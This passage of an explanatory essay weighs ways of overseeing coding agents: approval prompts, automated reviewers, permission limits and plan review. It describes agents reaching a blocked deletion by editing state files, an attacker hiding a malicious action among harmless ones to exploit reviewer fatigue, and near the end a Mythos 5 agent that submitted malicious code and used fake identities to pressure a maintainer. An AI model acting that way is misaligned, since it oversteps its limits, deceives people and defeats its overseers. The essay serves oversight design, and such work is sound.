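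That is a lot for a twentieth of the actions, but one irreversible action can be enough. If the deletion carries £500 of expected harm and each of the other 199 actions carries £1, the deletion accounts for about 72% of the total. If the software mistakenly picks ten other actions, they account for less than 2%, so reviewing them achieves almost nothing. Which actions she reviews matters much more than whether she reviews ten or twenty.

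The 47% depends on several assumptions. Dangerous actions are equally easy to recognise whatever their kind, nothing else catches the ones she doesn't see, and her catch rate drops all at once after the fiftieth prompt. The harm is also spread evenly over the session, and changing that assumption makes a large difference:

| When the harm occurs | Share she prevents by reviewing all 200 | Share of the harm that the ten must carry |
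|---|---|---|
| Evenly throughout | 8% | More than 47% |
| Only after the first 50 actions | 5% | More than 29% |
| Only in the first 50 actions | 17% | Ten can't do better |

The comparison also leaves out the time she saves. Reviewing 200 actions at 20 seconds each takes about 67 minutes. Spending that time on only ten would give her more than six minutes for each, enough to look up which database a command names. If that raised her catch rate to 50%, the ten would need to account for only 16% of the harm. But nobody has shown that people who get fewer prompts use the time this way. In Yan's experiment, participants who cut their prompts from 18 to about 11 did not scrutinise the rest any better.

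### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how safety changes as an agent's software refers more actions to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and had a language model score each one's risk. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, who made no mistakes at first. After a certain number of reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each further review, until it reached 20%.

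| Reviews before the reviewer starts to tire | Safest share of actions to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all actions are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety first rises as the software refers more actions to a person, because the person sees more of the dangerous ones. It then falls as the extra reviews tire the person out. These results come from a model, not a human experiment, and Turan acknowledges that the rise and fall follow from the assumption about fatigue. Anthropic's testers, for example, were far from perfect even at the start, so we can learn little about real reviewers from the percentages in the table.

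The safest share of actions to check, about two-thirds, is also much higher than ten in 200. But Turan chose mostly difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the safest share would probably be far lower.

In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the software referred 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who began to tire after 25 reviews, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it referred 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded equally often at both referral rates. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect real attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

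### Limits, plans and a short list

Software that enforces a limit checks every action and isn't subject to fatigue. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's own coding agents can reach expected websites, can't reach blocked ones, and need approval for unfamiliar ones. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within such limits. At that rate, about 14 of the 200 actions in the payment repair would need a further check.

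If too many ordinary actions still need review, OpenAI advises users to correct the limits before teaching a reviewer to approve more. But limits take work to maintain. Anthropic points out that somebody has to reconfigure a closed-off environment for each new thing the agent needs to do. Limits also don't prevent harm the agent can do with the access it needs. For example, the gift-card rule was an ordinary edit to a file the agent had to be able to change.

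Reviewing the agent's plan can catch a wrong goal or method before the agent has spent an hour on it. The developer does this only once per task, so she is unlikely to get tired, and users reject plans far more often than single actions. But reviewing the plan can't replace a check on the deletion.

The third option is to always require a person's approval for a short list of irreversible actions, which might include deleting customer records, sending money and publishing code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of almost a million sampled tool calls by customers' agents appeared irreversible. If the payment repair were typical, it would contain one or two such actions. The 0.8% figure is rough, because a model judged each call in isolation and couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

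With so few requests, each can offer more than a yes-or-no choice. The Singapore Consensus describes an option in Amazon's agent software that hands a proposed action back to the person, who can change its details or add information before it runs. The developer could use this to replace the live database's name with the test copy's, but only if the software recognises the action as a deletion.

### Letting the agent act unless told to stop

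Under command by negation, a captain reports what he intends to do and goes ahead unless his superior objects. The US Navy developed the practice in the 1980s, when its commanders were receiving too much information to direct every ship themselves.

American military doctrine equates this method with mission command. Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, disagrees because a superior who may object at any moment needs constant reports, which makes the method depend on communications that an enemy can cut. The method also leaves the final decision with someone far from the problem, and subordinates may take the need for permission as a sign of distrust. Schaub, an army major at the Naval War College, compared written doctrines and did not measure how fleets performed under either method.

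An agent doesn't need to feel trusted, but the developer still has to keep watching if its actions go ahead by default. Unlike an approval prompt, these actions don't wait for her, so she can miss one by looking away for a few seconds.

Command by negation therefore works best when a late objection is still useful. If the agent makes a bad edit, she can object ten minutes later and restore the file. The shop could make some deletions reversible too, for example by keeping deleted records in the database for 30 days. She would then have that long to object, instead of a few seconds.

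### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users of Claude Code seem to move towards this kind of supervision as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

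Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor their agents, and argues that laws should not require approval of every action. That reading is plausible, but the study doesn't show that experienced users are safer, because it didn't measure how much harm their agents did or how many dangerous actions the users stopped.

The interruptions have other possible explanations. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at the next prompt, so has less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The people who reached 750 sessions and those who gave up after ten may also have differed from the start.

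People most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. People seem to interrupt mainly to give the agent knowledge it lacks.

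The agent can also ask for that knowledge. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions put some of the checks where the agent is unsure. The agent wouldn't have asked about action 143, because it was confident that the database was a test copy.

### How an automated reviewer handles action 143

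An automated reviewer can check an action that neither the agent nor the developer has thought to question. In Anthropic's description of the one in Claude Code, a command to delete payment records would go through these steps:

1. The software checks whether the action is on a list of things that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or whether the user has already allowed it. The deletion is not on the list.
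2. It checks whether the action only edits a file inside the project folder, which it would allow. The deletion does not.
3. A model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and quickly answers whether to block the new one. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the first answer is to block, the model looks again and reasons through the case before it decides.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

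The reviewer would probably block the deletion. The developer asked for a repair and never mentioned deleting anything, and the reviewer is instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised.

The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In this case, the agent's belief that the database was a test copy could not mislead the reviewer. Anthropic removes the results because they may include text from a web page or file where an attacker has planted instructions. But the reviewer also misses useful facts, such as an earlier result showing that the database was live.

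The second look reduces interruptions but misses more dangerous actions. The quick answer alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the cases in which an agent had gone too far. With both looks, wrong blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the second look avoids about 810 wrong blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. By the rule above, that is worthwhile unless the dangerous action does over 780 times as much harm as a wrong block. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, so using the quick answer alone might well be better for a shop's live database.

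### What automated reviewers miss

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Approving a plan could cause the same mistake. If a developer has approved "clear the duplicates from the test database", the reviewer might take this as permission to delete records from the live database.

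Some harmful actions never reach the reviewer. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, 93 of them edits to project files, which the reviewer doesn't check. When the usual command for deleting something was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded its state, with much the same effect.

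Overall, 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission got through. Even among the 160 actions that the reviewer checked, it missed 70% of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Anthropic has since improved the reviewer, reducing the share of artificial attacks that got past it from 12% to 7% in tests with the AI safety company Apollo Research. But ambiguous instructions are common, and improving the reviewer doesn't help with edits that it doesn't check.

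OpenAI's reviewer has a similar gap because it checks only actions that would cross the agent's limits. In the example of 10,000 actions, it checked 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do harm without crossing a limit.

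A developer who only answers the three questions never sees the actions the reviewer wrongly allowed, but asking her to approve those too would add little. Suppose the reviewer blocks 89% of harmful deletions and she catches 5% of the rest, roughly as in Anthropic's experiment. Her check on the £500 deletion then prevents £2.75 of harm on average instead of £85. That check is still worth 38p, but checking an ordinary edit would now prevent less than a penny of harm. She could add more by checking something the reviewer can't see, such as whether the database is live.

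### Finished work, and a code change that a maintainer refused

Reviewing finished work interrupts people less often, but they can get into the habit of approving that too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents. The approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Of the reviewers whose rate changed noticeably, 65% approved more often and 35% less often.

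The reviewers also put less effort into their comments. The paper attributes this more to habit than to justified trust, though the agents' code might also have improved, leaving less to comment on. The paper recommends sharing reviews among more people and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often a reviewer disagrees with the agent, and whether that rate falls as the work gets more complex, since such a fall probably doesn't mean the work has fewer faults.

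A review of finished work can still stop serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes its July 2026 tests of seven models on simulated hacking challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer that the code would install malware, and the agent used a false account to try to discredit the student.

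The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the model companies' filters against hacking. It had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. Its security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

The maintainer's check was well placed by the rule above, because a malicious change could have reached everyone who used the software, and a maintainer loses little by refusing a stranger's code. Somebody who did not depend on the agent's account had also warned the maintainer, who could decide before the code did any damage. A developer reviewing her own agent's work is in a weaker position, because she wants the work finished and may have nobody to warn her.

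This is a single case under unusual conditions, so it can't show how often maintainers catch such changes. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. It is now restricting internet access in these tests and building monitoring that can block actions as they happen, so that protection no longer depends mainly on a stranger being alert.

### Half an hour for the payment repair

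The shop's developer would have spent half an hour on her 90 approval prompts. She could instead spend five minutes giving the agent a test copy of the database, denying it permission to change the live one, and making sure a backup exists. She could then spend ten minutes on the plan and tell the agent that customers often buy two gift cards in a row.

An automated reviewer could then check the agent's commands, including edits to any file that controls payments. The developer would see only requests to change live records, send refunds or release the new code. Each request would list the server, the number of records affected and the time of the last backup. If reviewing these requests took five minutes, she would have ten left to test the repair, starting with two purchases of the same gift card.

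No experiment has compared this arrangement with 90 prompts, and it would not suit every task. If she next asked the agent to e-mail 200 customers about their refunds, requiring her approval for each irreversible action would mean 200 prompts, because no e-mail can be undone. She would do better to approve the wording and the list of recipients once, and have the software refuse any other address or amount. The agent could then send five messages and wait while she checks them against the payment records before sending the other 195.
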